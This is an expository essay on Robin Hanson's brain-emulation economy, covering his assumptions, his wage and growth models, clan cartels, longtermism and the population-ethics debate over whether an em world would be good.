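# Robin Hanson's emulation economy: forecast, warning or ideal?

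## Hanson's emulation economy and its origins

Robin Hanson, an American economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that if engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software, the copied workers will compete with one another until most earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on. He developed the idea fully in *The Age of Em* (2016), which covers topics from the plumbing of future cities to their inhabitants' swearing habits. Few writers have described a future run by markets so explicitly. Those who have debated his account include philosophers concerned with the very long term, social democrats, Marxists and other economists.

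### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation, which Hanson now shortens to "em" and used to call an "upload", is a computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers have to scan the brain in enough detail to record which cells it contains, their types and how they connect. They also have to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They then link models of the cells in the pattern the scan recorded, run the result on a fast enough computer and give it eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, real or simulated. If the cell models are good enough, the em will answer a question or do a job much as the original person would have.

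Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson explained why to the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, by comparing it to moving software between computers. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can study what the program does and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so the old program runs unchanged. Programmers call this porting, and it works even when they don't know how the program does its job. In Hanson's comparison, the brain is the old computer and the person's mind is the program. Ordinary artificial intelligence research corresponds to writing a new program.

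In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to copy brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees, and that a builder needs to know only how each type of cell processes signals. He named three technologies that must mature (cheap computers, detailed scans and cell models) and conceded that none is good enough yet, though all three probably will be within roughly a century. The cell models are the least certain. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain should exist, because physics is local and brains keep working through small disturbances, but he admitted that it might be hard to find.

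An em made this way has human memories and desires, and would wake up convinced that it was the person who lay down for the scan. Hanson mostly leaves aside the question of whether it would feel anything. He wrote in 1994 that an em must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. That is enough for predicting wages, but not for judging whether the em world would be good or bad.

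### From a magazine essay to a book

The 1994 essay came out in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. It starts from the possibility that designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest tasks engineers will ever face. In that case, computers might match the raw power of a brain long before anyone could program them to think, and porting an existing mind to a computer could produce machine intelligence sooner.

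Hanson was excited that uploads could be copied. A human worker takes two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an upload is ready for work at once, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories turn out hardware for them. Most of the later book is already here in outline: a population explosion, falling wages, copies of a few people filling most jobs, and advice to ordinary readers to hold assets that do not depend on their pay. More whimsically, Hanson imagined an upload in a body seven millimetres tall, moving about 260 times faster than a human and giving off so much heat that it would glow like Tinkerbell.

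He returned to the subject several times in 2008. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he told engineers to expect a break in economic history more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He also took the topic to a London meeting on the engineering of future people, in *Economics of brain emulation* (Hanson, 2008). Oxford University Press published the hardback of *The Age of Em* on 1 June 2016. The revised paperback followed two years later, with 18 per cent more text and 42 per cent more citations.

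Ems were common in science fiction long before Hanson wrote about them, and he does not claim to have invented them. Other writers had mostly asked whether an em would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person as the human it was copied from. Hanson assumed ems would exist and applied textbook results to them from a series of disciplines, starting with physics and ending with sociology. He told Fitch that he was trying to be contrarian about one big assumption and conventional about everything else.

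### Life in the em world

Most ems, many billions and perhaps trillions, live in a few cities on Earth. Hanson describes these cities in his *Introduction* and opening chapters as tall, hot and packed. Racks of computers fill about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport the other half. Rivers of iced water flow in, and hot wind rises into clouds overhead. The inhabitants seldom look at any of this. They work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, where nobody has to be hungry, cold or ill.

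An em's speed depends on how much hardware somebody pays for. Doubling the speed roughly doubles the cost, across a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a hundred-year career takes five weeks of calendar time, and a robot body that feels natural to control is two millimetres tall. Signals also seem slow to these ems, so they can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, which is one reason the cities are so dense. Bosses and programmers run faster than other workers, and speed becomes a mark of class.

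Nearly all ems are copies of about a thousand people. The copies of one original form a clan, which shares a single name, such as "John", and is legally responsible for what its members do. Hanson does not insist on a thousand. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he spoke of a few hundred originals, and in 1994 he imagined that a few dozen might be enough. With any of these numbers, almost nobody alive today would have a copied descendant of any importance.

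Spurs do most of the labor in Hanson's em economy. A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task, often about an hour long by the em's own clock, and that then ends or retires to a far slower speed. Using spurs saves employers a half to two thirds of the cost, but what the spur learned is lost. Hanson expects ems to treat the ending of a spur as a decision about what to remember, closer to losing the memory of a party than to dying. His reason is that ems who felt otherwise would get less work and make fewer copies. This is still a guess about psychology, and much of the moral argument over the em world depends on it.

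Ems who last longer than a single task work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Competition among copies has pushed their wages down close to the cost of their hardware. They are also an elite, whose ability and drive Hanson compares to those of Olympic medallists and heads of state, and he thinks most of them would love their jobs.

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans quickly lose all their jobs. He told Klein that machines unlike people can leave people plenty to do, but ems are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. Humans live away from the cities, somewhat like retirees, on returns from investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the amount they own grows fast.

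However, that comfort applies only to people as a group. A person with no investments, insurance or government help has nothing to live on, and Fitch included the deaths of such people when listing the book's predictions to Hanson. Hanson replied by comparing them to the farmers whom industry pushed to the margins. A farmer who wanted his descendants at the centre of things could send his children to the city, and parents now could hope that their children become ems. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, though, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Hanson foresees parents of very promising young children being asked for permission to scan them for the em economy.

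### The assumptions behind it

Hanson calls his picture a baseline scenario: a simple first model, with competitive markets and little regulation, from which he thinks other cases are easiest to work out. It rests on these assumptions:

- Engineers can make ems cheaply, copy them and run them at different speeds, but cannot usefully redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks.
- Other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.
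- Markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly, so supply and demand set wages and prices.
- People create ems mainly to fill paying jobs, in which an em produces a few times what its hardware costs, and no worldwide authority restricts the copying.
- The era has settled down. The model describes how the em economy runs, and leaves the upheaval of getting there mostly aside.

Hanson's scenario is a market world because regulation is light and ems are copied for paid work. A state that emulated ten thousand of its citizens and banned further copies would have ems but not Hanson's economy. He briefly discusses variations like this, including laws against copying and stronger global governance. He says he chose his scenario partly for simplicity, and told Fitch that, like other theorists, he looks for the keys under the lamppost.

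Hanson derives subsistence wages from cheap copying and competition, so they are not on his list of assumptions. Fitch had put Malthusian conditions, in which population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, among the book's starting points. Hanson replied that some of the items Fitch had listed were consequences of the analysis. A critic who rejects the conclusion that wages fall to subsistence therefore has to identify a false assumption or an error in the derivation.

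### A short era, perhaps within a century

Hanson sets the em world in the next hundred years or so, and he thinks the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time. People often bring it up in arguments about the far future, which wrongly suggests that it is millions of years away.

Both estimates come from a pattern he sees in economic history. By his figures, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles every 15. Each era lasted between seven and ten doublings. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and more than 60 at the second. In a passage of the 2008 essay quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson projected another jump of the same size and arrived at an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Applying his factors to the 15-year doubling time gives a slower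 range of three weeks to three months. In the book he says a month or so, possibly less, and adds a second estimate based on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass.

If the economy doubles every month, ten doublings take ten months, and an era that short could end almost before humans had adjusted to it. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience two calendar years as two millennia. Hanson calls these predictions fantastic and admits that they rest on poorly understood regularities in a handful of data points. He says he does not know what would come after the em era.

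Hanson treats the very distant future separately from the em era. In the opening chapters, he argues that innovation must eventually run out and that, unless some government can regulate reproduction everywhere, populations will then grow until living standards are near subsistence, as they have been for almost all animals and most humans who ever lived. He calls present-day affluence a brief "dreamtime". The em era would be a move back towards subsistence, and so an early example of what he expects in the long run.

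### Hanson and longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters hold that future people count morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that our choices now can affect their lives. Plant (2023) reviewed one of the main statements of the case, the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future: A Million-Year View*.

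Hanson has been close to this movement without quite belonging to it. He was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for years, and the institute congratulated him when *Age of Em* appeared. The notice only repeats the summary from his website, so it is evidence of a connection but not that the institute agreed with him. MacAskill suggested the book's title. When MacAskill's book came out, Hanson wrote in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that he agreed with most of it, including that the future might be very big, that this matters a lot, and that people should be willing to do a lot to prevent extinction, collapse or stagnation.

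Hanson accepts the longtermists' view of what is at stake but distrusts the control that some of them want. MacAskill would like institutions strong enough to restrain competition between value systems while humanity works out which values are best. Hanson thinks such institutions would freeze values in place much sooner than competition would. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, had already attacked the proposal that humanity, once safe from extinction, should spend thousands of years or more deliberating about what is valuable.

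### Forecast, warning or ideal

Read as a forecast, the em economy is conditional on its assumptions. Hanson puts the odds that every detail is right at less than one in a thousand. In *Age of Em Paperback* (2018), a blog post announcing the revised edition, he claims at least a 5 per cent chance both that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis of what follows is mostly correct. The two figures are compatible because the second allows for many mistakes. Testing the forecast means asking whether its assumptions are likely to hold and whether the low wages he predicts would follow if they did.

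Other readers take the scenario as a warning about where competition leads if nobody restrains it. Hanson rejects that use in the book's epigraph, taken from his essay *The rapacious hardscrapple frontier* (2008), where he writes that the future is neither the realization of our hopes nor "a warning to mend our ways". Readers can still use the scenario as a warning, though, and Hanson himself calls it troubling.

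The remaining possibility is that the em economy is an ideal. Hanson told Klein, "I'm not advocating for this world," and in the preface to the 2018 paperback he declines to say whether he loves or hates it, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to fit. But he isn't entirely neutral. In the book's policy chapter, he concludes that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, since so many of its inhabitants would find their lives worth living, and he recommends speeding up research on cell models. He gave similar advice in 1994, arguing that delay would make the change more sudden and its gains less equal. A person who dreaded the em world could accept that argument too.

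## Why Hanson expects wages to fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson's case for low wages starts with his explanation of why wages are high today. Workers are scarce because they can't be built quickly, as machines can, so employers have to pay well for them. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that a person with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than a person with five hundred, so the supply of people holds the economy back.

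Industrial countries have escaped Malthusian conditions, and Hanson argued in 1994 that ordinary humans should continue to do so as long as the economy grows faster than their population can. Ems lose that protection because factories can make them like any other machine. The economist Bryan Caplan dislikes much of Hanson's book but agrees on this point. On Econlib he called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thought it would finally fit minds that people can copy like software.

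### A lawyer decides whether to copy herself

Hanson's 1994 essay imagines an upload, a contract lawyer, who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay to have her copied. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could practise law, whether it would find its life worth living depends mostly on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living.

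If lawyers earn well above the lawyer's minimum, her copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lawyer therefore doesn't need to be rich or generous. She may also like the company of copies or resent them as rivals. Hanson lets those feelings lower or raise her minimum, but she still agrees to be copied above some expected income.

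She keeps agreeing to be copied as long as lawyers earn more than that income. Her copies have the same preferences and also agree, until a lawyer's pay has dropped to her minimum. Most other lawyers may find the idea repellent and refuse to copy themselves, but their pay still falls because their clients can hire one of her copies instead. The wage for the whole profession ends up near the lowest that any one upload willing to be copied will accept. There are then more lawyers than before, but many of the old ones are out of work, and a large fraction of those still practising are her copies.

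This is why Hanson's argument needs only a few willing uploads. He adds in a footnote that there must be too many of them to conspire to keep their wages high. A lone willing lawyer could limit the number of her copies and charge more.

Hanson expected some obstacles to slow the fall in wages without stopping it. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. A large group of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work, though people hiring a contract lawyer might prefer a standard one with a long record. If no upload knew a trade, lenders would fund one to learn it as soon as the wage covered the cost of learning.

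Wages stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate, or when a further cut would damage the work so badly that workers couldn't earn even the lower wage. Hanson conceded that few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages, so with present values the fall would stop early. But he expected values to change, because copying favours the few who will accept less.

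### What an em's wage has to cover

Hanson later turned the story into a rule, which he gave in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the time when he was still writing the book. Once factories can make em computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job falls to the sum of these costs:

- renting and running enough hardware for one em brain;
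- training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

The extra payoff arises because clans need to recover their training costs. Suppose one clan has already trained an em for a job and a rival is considering the same. If competition between them would push the wage down to the cost of hardware, the rival would never recover its training costs, so it stays out. The first clan can then charge as much as clients will pay. A rival enters only if the wage leaves it some margin, and that margin becomes part of the price.

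As an invented example of the rule, suppose a million human lawyers earn $150,000 a year each, and clients spend $150 billion a year on legal work however many lawyers there are. Running an em lawyer costs $10,000 a year. Training one costs $500,000, which its backers can spread over all its copies and want to recover within a year. A margin of $1,000 a year on each copy is enough to attract a rival.

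| Em lawyers | Human lawyers | Going wage | Lowest wage that covers a copy's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | about $150,000 | $61,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about $150,000 | $11,500 |
| 1 million | 1 million | $75,000 | about $11,000 |
| 4 million | 1 million | $30,000 | about $11,000 |
| 13.6 million | none | about $11,000 | about $11,000 |

Training is the largest cost when there are ten copies, at $50,000 per copy, but it falls to fifty cents per copy when there are a million. Investors keep making copies as long as the going wage is higher than the figure in the last column, and in this example they stop at about 13.6 million. By then the wage is too low for a human to live on, and clients get more than thirteen times as much legal work for the same money.

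The floor can also fall if running an em gets cheaper. If the cost halved to $5,000, the wage in this example would fall to $6,000 and the number of lawyers would grow to 25 million. Hanson expects something like this to happen throughout the em era. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he writes that computing hardware is the main cost of em labour and gets exponentially cheaper, so median wages fall with it. This would hurt a human who has to buy food and rent a room, but not an em already living at the floor, since half the wage would still pay for the same running time.

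Rest also costs money. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four. Hanson told io9 that this is why spurs are so much cheaper. A clan that lets all its workers rest has to charge more than one that relies on spurs, so the price of labour depends partly on how willing ems are to end when a task is done.

### A thousand scans and a thousand tweaks

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on and its supporting utilities. He estimates that this will happen by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

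A thousand people is a very small sample of humanity, but applying each of the tweaks separately to each scan would give a million slightly different candidates. For most jobs, several of these should be about equally good, so an employer wouldn't have to pay any of them much above cost.

"Within a factor of four" is looser than the word "subsistence" suggests. In the invented example, where an em costs $10,000 a year to run, its wage could be as high as $40,000. An em earning that much could pay for three idle years for every year it worked, or for substantial help for retired copies. An em earning $11,000 would have almost nothing left over. Hanson calls both Malthusian, but someone deciding whether the em world was worth having might feel quite differently about them.

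He also expects pay to differ less between workers. Surgeons earn more than cleaners today partly because few people can do surgery. Once anyone can copy the best surgeon, surgeons will be no scarcer than cleaners. In a book passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says wages would still vary with the cost of training but would no longer reward people much for being smarter, healthier or prettier. Employers who now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors once both cost the same.

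According to that passage, the result holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves into new jobs and they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

### A growth model with artificial workers

The contract lawyer shows what happens in one trade. For the whole economy, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard growth model, in which output depends on the amounts of several inputs:

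Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y is the rate at which the economy produces things, and A is the general level of technology. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education and training. L is labour, which Hanson defines as the number of working humans plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. For example, if α is 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

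The important choice in the model is whether machines count as labour. Ordinary computers are a separate input that complements labour, so adding more of them makes each worker more valuable, as spreadsheets did for accountants. Intelligent machines are included in L with the humans. Because they substitute for human labour, each worker becomes less valuable as more of them are added.

In competitive markets, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this model is αY/L. At first, intelligent machines are too expensive to build, so humans do all the work. During this period the wage rises with output per person, as it has for most of the industrial era. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually the yearly cost of owning an intelligent machine falls to the human wage. Investors then start building them, and whenever the wage rises above that cost, they build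 more until the wage comes back down.

The yearly cost of a computer is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. The second rate is included because a computer bought today will be worth less next year. Both rates are constant when the economy grows steadily, so the wage falls exactly as fast as the price of computers.

Hanson tried deliberately cautious numbers, giving labour an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and ordinary computers 0.02. He assumed that the human population grew by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improved by 1 per cent a year and computer prices halved every two years. This economy grows by a familiar 4.3 per cent a year without intelligent machines, and by 45 per cent with them, doubling every 18 months. Growth speeds up mainly because falling computer prices now affect inputs whose exponents add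 up to 0.27, instead of a single input with an exponent of 0.02. Factories also begin to produce labour, which used to grow only as fast as the human population.

With the same numbers, output rises about two and a half times over two years and the number of workers rises about fivefold, so each worker's wage halves.

In this simple version, machines become able to do every human job at once. Hanson therefore built another model with a continuous range of jobs, in which people are only slightly better than computers at some and far better at others. Computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. Each job that a computer does well still makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so human wages can rise for a long time while automation spreads. If the human advantage has a limit, even in the hardest jobs, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If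 the advantage keeps growing quickly enough as computers get close to the last jobs, wages can keep rising.

He also allowed for services that people want only from other people. If enough of these survive to keep the exponent on human labour at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with total output. This demand would not protect the wages of ems unless customers counted them as people too.

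Hanson assumes that investors can build intelligent machines without limit, that the machines replace people completely, and that competition sets their pay. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising that workers in the model earn what a machine costs, and it would be easy to read too much into that result. He also assumes that machines appear as soon as somebody pays for them and never wear out. The growth rates are even less certain. Hanson noted that a projection from past growth put the jump to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025, and that date has passed without such a jump.

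In Hanson's model, wages rise as machines replace workers, and fall only once machines can do most jobs. People often object that wages have risen over two hundred years of such replacement, but the model predicts that rise too, so it can't show whether the fall is coming.

### Poor workers and a large wage bill

After Hanson's 2012 talk, an audience member asked whether falling wages were compatible with very fast growth. Hanson answered that the population would grow much faster than wages fell. The total paid in wages can therefore rise even as each worker gets less. In the lawyer example, the total stays at $150 billion while the number of people sharing it grows from a million to 13.6 million. In the growth model, workers together always receive a quarter of output.

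In *The Age of Em*, Hanson goes further and says that wages take up a growing share of world income, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans. A reason he suggested in 1994 is that employers use more labour and fewer tools when labour is cheap. *Variations* describes the same trend, in which workplaces replace some kinds of tools with more em minds. If employers switch from tools to labour readily enough, total wages can grow faster than the rest of the economy. The growth model leaves out this effect because the form of its equation fixes labour's share of income.

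However, in his reply to a review by the sociologist Steve Fuller, Hanson wrote that he expected capital's share of total income to remain high and its ownership to be very unequal. This doesn't strictly contradict the book, since capital's share could shrink and still be high, but someone who read only the reply would get quite a different picture.

Each of the 13.6 million em lawyers receives $11,000 and pays $10,000 of it for computers, power and cooling. As a group they earn $150 billion and pay out $136 billion, some of which goes to other ems who build and run the equipment and the rest to its owners. Loan repayments reduce what ems keep even further. In 1994 Hanson wanted a large part of upload wages to go to the people who had financed the copying, because this was how ordinary humans could profit from the change. Labour's share is large when measured by what ems are paid, but much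 smaller after these payments. Hanson's reply to Fuller doesn't mention this distinction, but it is the easiest way to reconcile his statements.

The figure also depends on who legally owns the em. If a firm owns it and pays its running costs directly, an accountant will record a return on the firm's property and no wage, even though the em does the same work on the same hardware. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand can predict the price of labour but not whether ems will be slaves or citizens. He added that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, because there is hardly anything left for the owner to take.

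Other economic writing on automation usually counts only humans as labour. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero. Hanson forecasts a rising share because he counts ems as labour, but human workers lose almost all of their share in his forecast too.

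So a high labour share wouldn't show that ordinary people were doing well. Humans who lived comfortably would live on their assets rather than their wages, as Caplan and Hanson agreed in an earlier exchange on Econlib.

### What if clans hold back copies?

The assumption that ems won't organise looks like the weakest part of the argument, because Hanson describes clans as very good at organising. They negotiate for their members, share a reputation and decide together how many copies to make. In 1994 he already expected some families of copies to centralise that decision to control prices.

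Clans more or less have to coordinate their copies' wages. A clan that spends heavily on training and then lets its copies undercut one another down to the cost of hardware never recovers the money. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback, Hanson says that clans that can't coordinate their own wage negotiations drop out of the em world for this reason. That explains why the surviving clans would have discipline, but not how they would enforce it. A copy that will be switched off unless it finds work has a strong reason to accept slightly less than the wage its clan has agreed to, and little to lose by breaking a contract.

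Even if the discipline holds, a clan still has to compete with other clans, so the premium it can charge is limited to how much more its work is worth than the next best clan's. Hanson estimated this lead for a trade in which the clans are the best of ten billion people and ability follows a bell curve. The best of ten billion is about 6.4 standard deviations above average, but only about 0.15 standard deviations above the second best. Using the spread of wages in today's economy, he calculates that the best person in the world at a task is four or five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the runner-up. If the clan spends its whole advantage on leisure, each worker gets an extra 20 minutes a day.

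Clans could do better by setting wages together. Hanson calculates that if the best two did this and competed only with the third, the best clan's workers would gain 30 minutes a day instead of 20, and the second's would gain 10 instead of none. He thinks the best few can probably coordinate to some extent.

Extending Hanson's figures suggests that even a much larger agreement wouldn't gain its members much. The thousandth best of ten billion people is still about 5.2 standard deviations above average. If the top thousand in some trade formed a cartel, the best of them would be only about a third more productive than the best person outside it, and could charge only about a third more before clients went elsewhere.

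An outsider would also have a strong motive to enter the market. Suppose the clans in the lawyer example agreed to stop at five million lawyers, which keeps the wage at $30,000. A new clan that added a million copies would push the wage down to $25,000 but still clear $14,000 a year on each copy, or $14 billion in total. Hanson also expects some "open source" ems, who would let anyone copy them and would do any job for the price of their hardware. Other ems could then charge extra only for being better than the open source ones.

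This reply works best once there are scans of many people. Early on, a few companies may own all the scans, each of which destroyed a brain and cost a great deal to make. An agreement among the first few dozen clans would face no competition from outsiders until somebody paid for another scan. Hanson's forecast is about the settled em economy, so an early cartel doesn't refute it. But the em era may last only a year or two, so the early period could be a large part of it. A government-backed cartel might also last much longer than one that has to police itself.

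### Rare talents

A talent can be rare among humans and still be cheap among ems, because copies of one willing person who has it can fill every job that needs it. It earns a high wage only if nobody else comes close to matching it. Hanson's 3 per cent figure depends on a bell curve, and he points out that many human qualities have more extreme outliers than a bell curve predicts. As a rough check, he looked at the five richest people on Earth and found that each had been, on average, about 10 per cent richer than the next. A lead of that size would be worth about an hour of leisure a day.

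That is still a modest premium. But in some trades the best clan may be so far ahead, through talent or centuries of subjective experience, that the runner-up offers little competition. The best clan's workers could then earn far more than their hardware costs. Hanson allows for such exceptions when he says that *almost* all wages come within a factor of four. The workers might not receive the surplus themselves. When a commenter pressed him, Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how clans would spend a surplus and said he had only calculated its size.

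### Scarce computers and scarce land

Hanson's wage rule assumes that factories can make em computers quickly. If they can't, wages stay higher, but the workers don't benefit.

Suppose the lawyer example had only enough hardware for five million lawyers. Clients again pay $30,000 for each, but this time any number of copies would like to run, and they compete for the machines. They bid up the rent until hardware and power take about $29,000 of the wage, leaving each em with the same $1,000 as before. The extra money goes to whoever owns the chips, whereas a cartel of clans would have kept it for itself.

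Land and energy work in a similar way. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that these inputs are likely to become the main constraint in the long run because investment can't expand them, and that human wages will very plausibly end up below subsistence as a result. In his reply to Fuller, Hanson doubted that energy would run short within the one or two years of the em era, and he estimates that an em uses much less of it than a human brain running at the same speed. But space near the centre of an em city would be scarce, because fast ems have to be close together to meet without delay. Their wages would have to cover the high rents they paid to be there.

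Rising land prices matter more to biological humans than rising chip prices. Landowners grow richer as the em economy bids for their land, but renters must pay more for housing while the market value of their work falls to that of a machine.

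## The case that the emulation economy would be a good future

The em lawyer in the wage example earns $11,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it for computers, power and cooling. Hanson thinks she could still have a good life, because an em has to buy so little else. Subsistence sounds like misery largely because humans living on it have often been hungry, cold or ill, and an em could be just as poor without suffering any of these.

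### Comfort on a subsistence wage

Ems also need not suffer exhaustion, pain, grime or unexpected death, Hanson writes, mostly because they live in virtual bodies. These bodies are all spectacularly good-looking, and the software that runs their surroundings can rule out direct violence. Accidents aren't fatal because storage is cheap enough for an em to save a copy of itself at least every five minutes of its own time, so it loses only a few minutes of memory in a crash.

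Retirement is cheap too. Hanson expects ems to lose mental flexibility after a few centuries of experience, and those who can no longer compete for work can switch to a much slower speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an em that has saved only $10 when running at human speed costs $100 a year. At a thousandth of that speed it needs ten cents a year, which 1 per cent interest on its savings would cover. It can then run for as long as its bank and data centre survive, though that may not be long by its own clock, since it experiences only about a week every twenty calendar years.

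Hanson also denies that such low pay amounts to slavery. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a commenter who is evidently Hanson pointed out that most humans who ever lived were poor, yet the typical poor person did not live like a slave. Another reader replied that ems who cared about pleasant surroundings would lose their jobs to ems who cared only about work. Hanson answered that an office can be luxurious without being distracting. He is probably right about the office, because a beautiful virtual room need not cost much more to run than an ugly one. But every hour off uses hardware that somebody has to pay for, so competition threatens an em's leisure far more than its comfort.

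Whether ems count as poor depends partly on wording. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* suggested that ems could equally be described as richer than we are, but with high living expenses. The reviewer cared more about whether ems' pay would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. In a reply under the review, a commenter who appears to be Hanson guessed that 10 per cent was typical, the same margin as the em lawyer's.

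Hanson adds that productive people tend to be happier, and the em economy copies productive people. He concludes that most ems would think it good to be an em. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares readers who recoil from this future to parents considering disowning a child. Foragers often despised how farmers lived, and farmers often despised how industrial workers lived. He says that before disowning a child, parents should study how the child lives and what it is proud of. If they still want to disown it, he "cannot confidently say" that they are wrong.

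### What Hanson counts as good

Hanson thinks that creating a pleasant life is a good deed, which doesn't follow simply from the life being pleasant. He explained why in a 2006 email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had attacked Hanson's 1994 essay in a book. The exchange appeared as Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes suspected that Hanson secretly approved of the future he forecast, and in answering Hughes's questions, Hanson stated moral views that he had mostly kept out of the essay.

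Hanson was inclined to think that creatures who might exist should count in our moral calculations. He wrote that it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, just as he appreciates that others created him and thinks they deserve praise for it. He also thought that copies of one em would soon differ enough for us to treat them as separate people rather than as one rich clan.

If possible people matter morally, then limits on copying harm the uploads they prevent from existing. Hanson told Hughes that these uploads would be the poorest of all in dollar terms. A policy that greatly raised wages would do so by preventing most uploads from existing, and he thought this must count against it, though it need not be decisive. He added that nobody should feel very confident about such opinions.

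Hughes replied that only people who exist have rights. He agreed that we should want everyone who will live in the future to be as happy as possible, but thought we had no obligation to create more people. On his view, limiting the number of copies so that the existing ones live better wrongs nobody.

He then asked whether Hanson accepted the repugnant conclusion. Derek Parfit gave that name to an implication of the total view, which holds that one population is better than another if it has more total well-being. *Population ethics meets genetic enhancement* quotes Parfit's statement of the conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Hanson said that this had never seemed repugnant to him, and that the upload scenario was a concrete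 case of it.

### Ten billion humans and a trillion ems

An example with invented numbers shows how much the case depends on the total view. Each life gets a score, where zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it and 50 is a comfortable human life today. The average view, the main alternative considered here, ranks populations by well-being per person.

| World | Total well-being | Average well-being |
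|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 50, no ems | 500 billion | 50 |
| The same humans and 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2,500 billion | about 2.5 |
| The same humans and 1 trillion ems at 60 | 60,500 billion | about 60 |
| The same humans and 1 trillion ems at −1 | −500 billion | about −0.5 |

If em lives are just worth living, with a score of 2, adding the ems multiplies the total by five and divides the average by twenty. Adding them is an improvement under the total view as long as their lives are worth living (above zero), but under the average view only if their lives are better than ours (above 50).

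Because ems run faster than humans, they outweigh humans even more if we count experienced time instead of heads. A trillion ems at the typical speed then outweigh ten billion humans by 100,000 to one, rather than 100 to one. The two turning points stay at zero and 50. Counting time is also a more sensible way to treat spurs, since a head count gives a copy that lasts an hour the same weight as one that lasts a century.

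Anyone who rejects Hanson's verdict by appealing to the average also has awkward consequences to defend. By that standard, a child whose life scores 49 in a world that averages 50 makes the world worse by being born, although she is glad to be alive and harms nobody. And if everyone scores −10, adding a person who scores −5 counts as an improvement.

The em world may not be a case of the repugnant conclusion, though, because Parfit's population is defined by low well-being rather than low income. Whether poor ems would also have low well-being depends on what stops wages from falling. In the 1994 story, the lawyer keeps agreeing to new copies until the next one would barely find its life worth living. If that limit stops the fall, supply and demand produce something very like Parfit's large population. But wages also can't fall below the cost of an em's hardware. If clans would gladly make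 copies for even less than that, wages stop at the hardware cost while the lives are still well worth living, and the more eager ems are to exist, the better those lives may be.

### Whether to believe contented workers

Hanson's ems are very keen to exist because the economy has selected them for it, but selection doesn't by itself make their reports of contentment false. Suppose engineers scan a hundred people, and ninety-nine hate em life and refuse to make copies, while one likes it. Before long almost every em is a copy of that one person, and a survey finds almost everyone content. The survey would badly mislead the ninety-nine about how they would fare as ems, but it would be right about the ems who exist.

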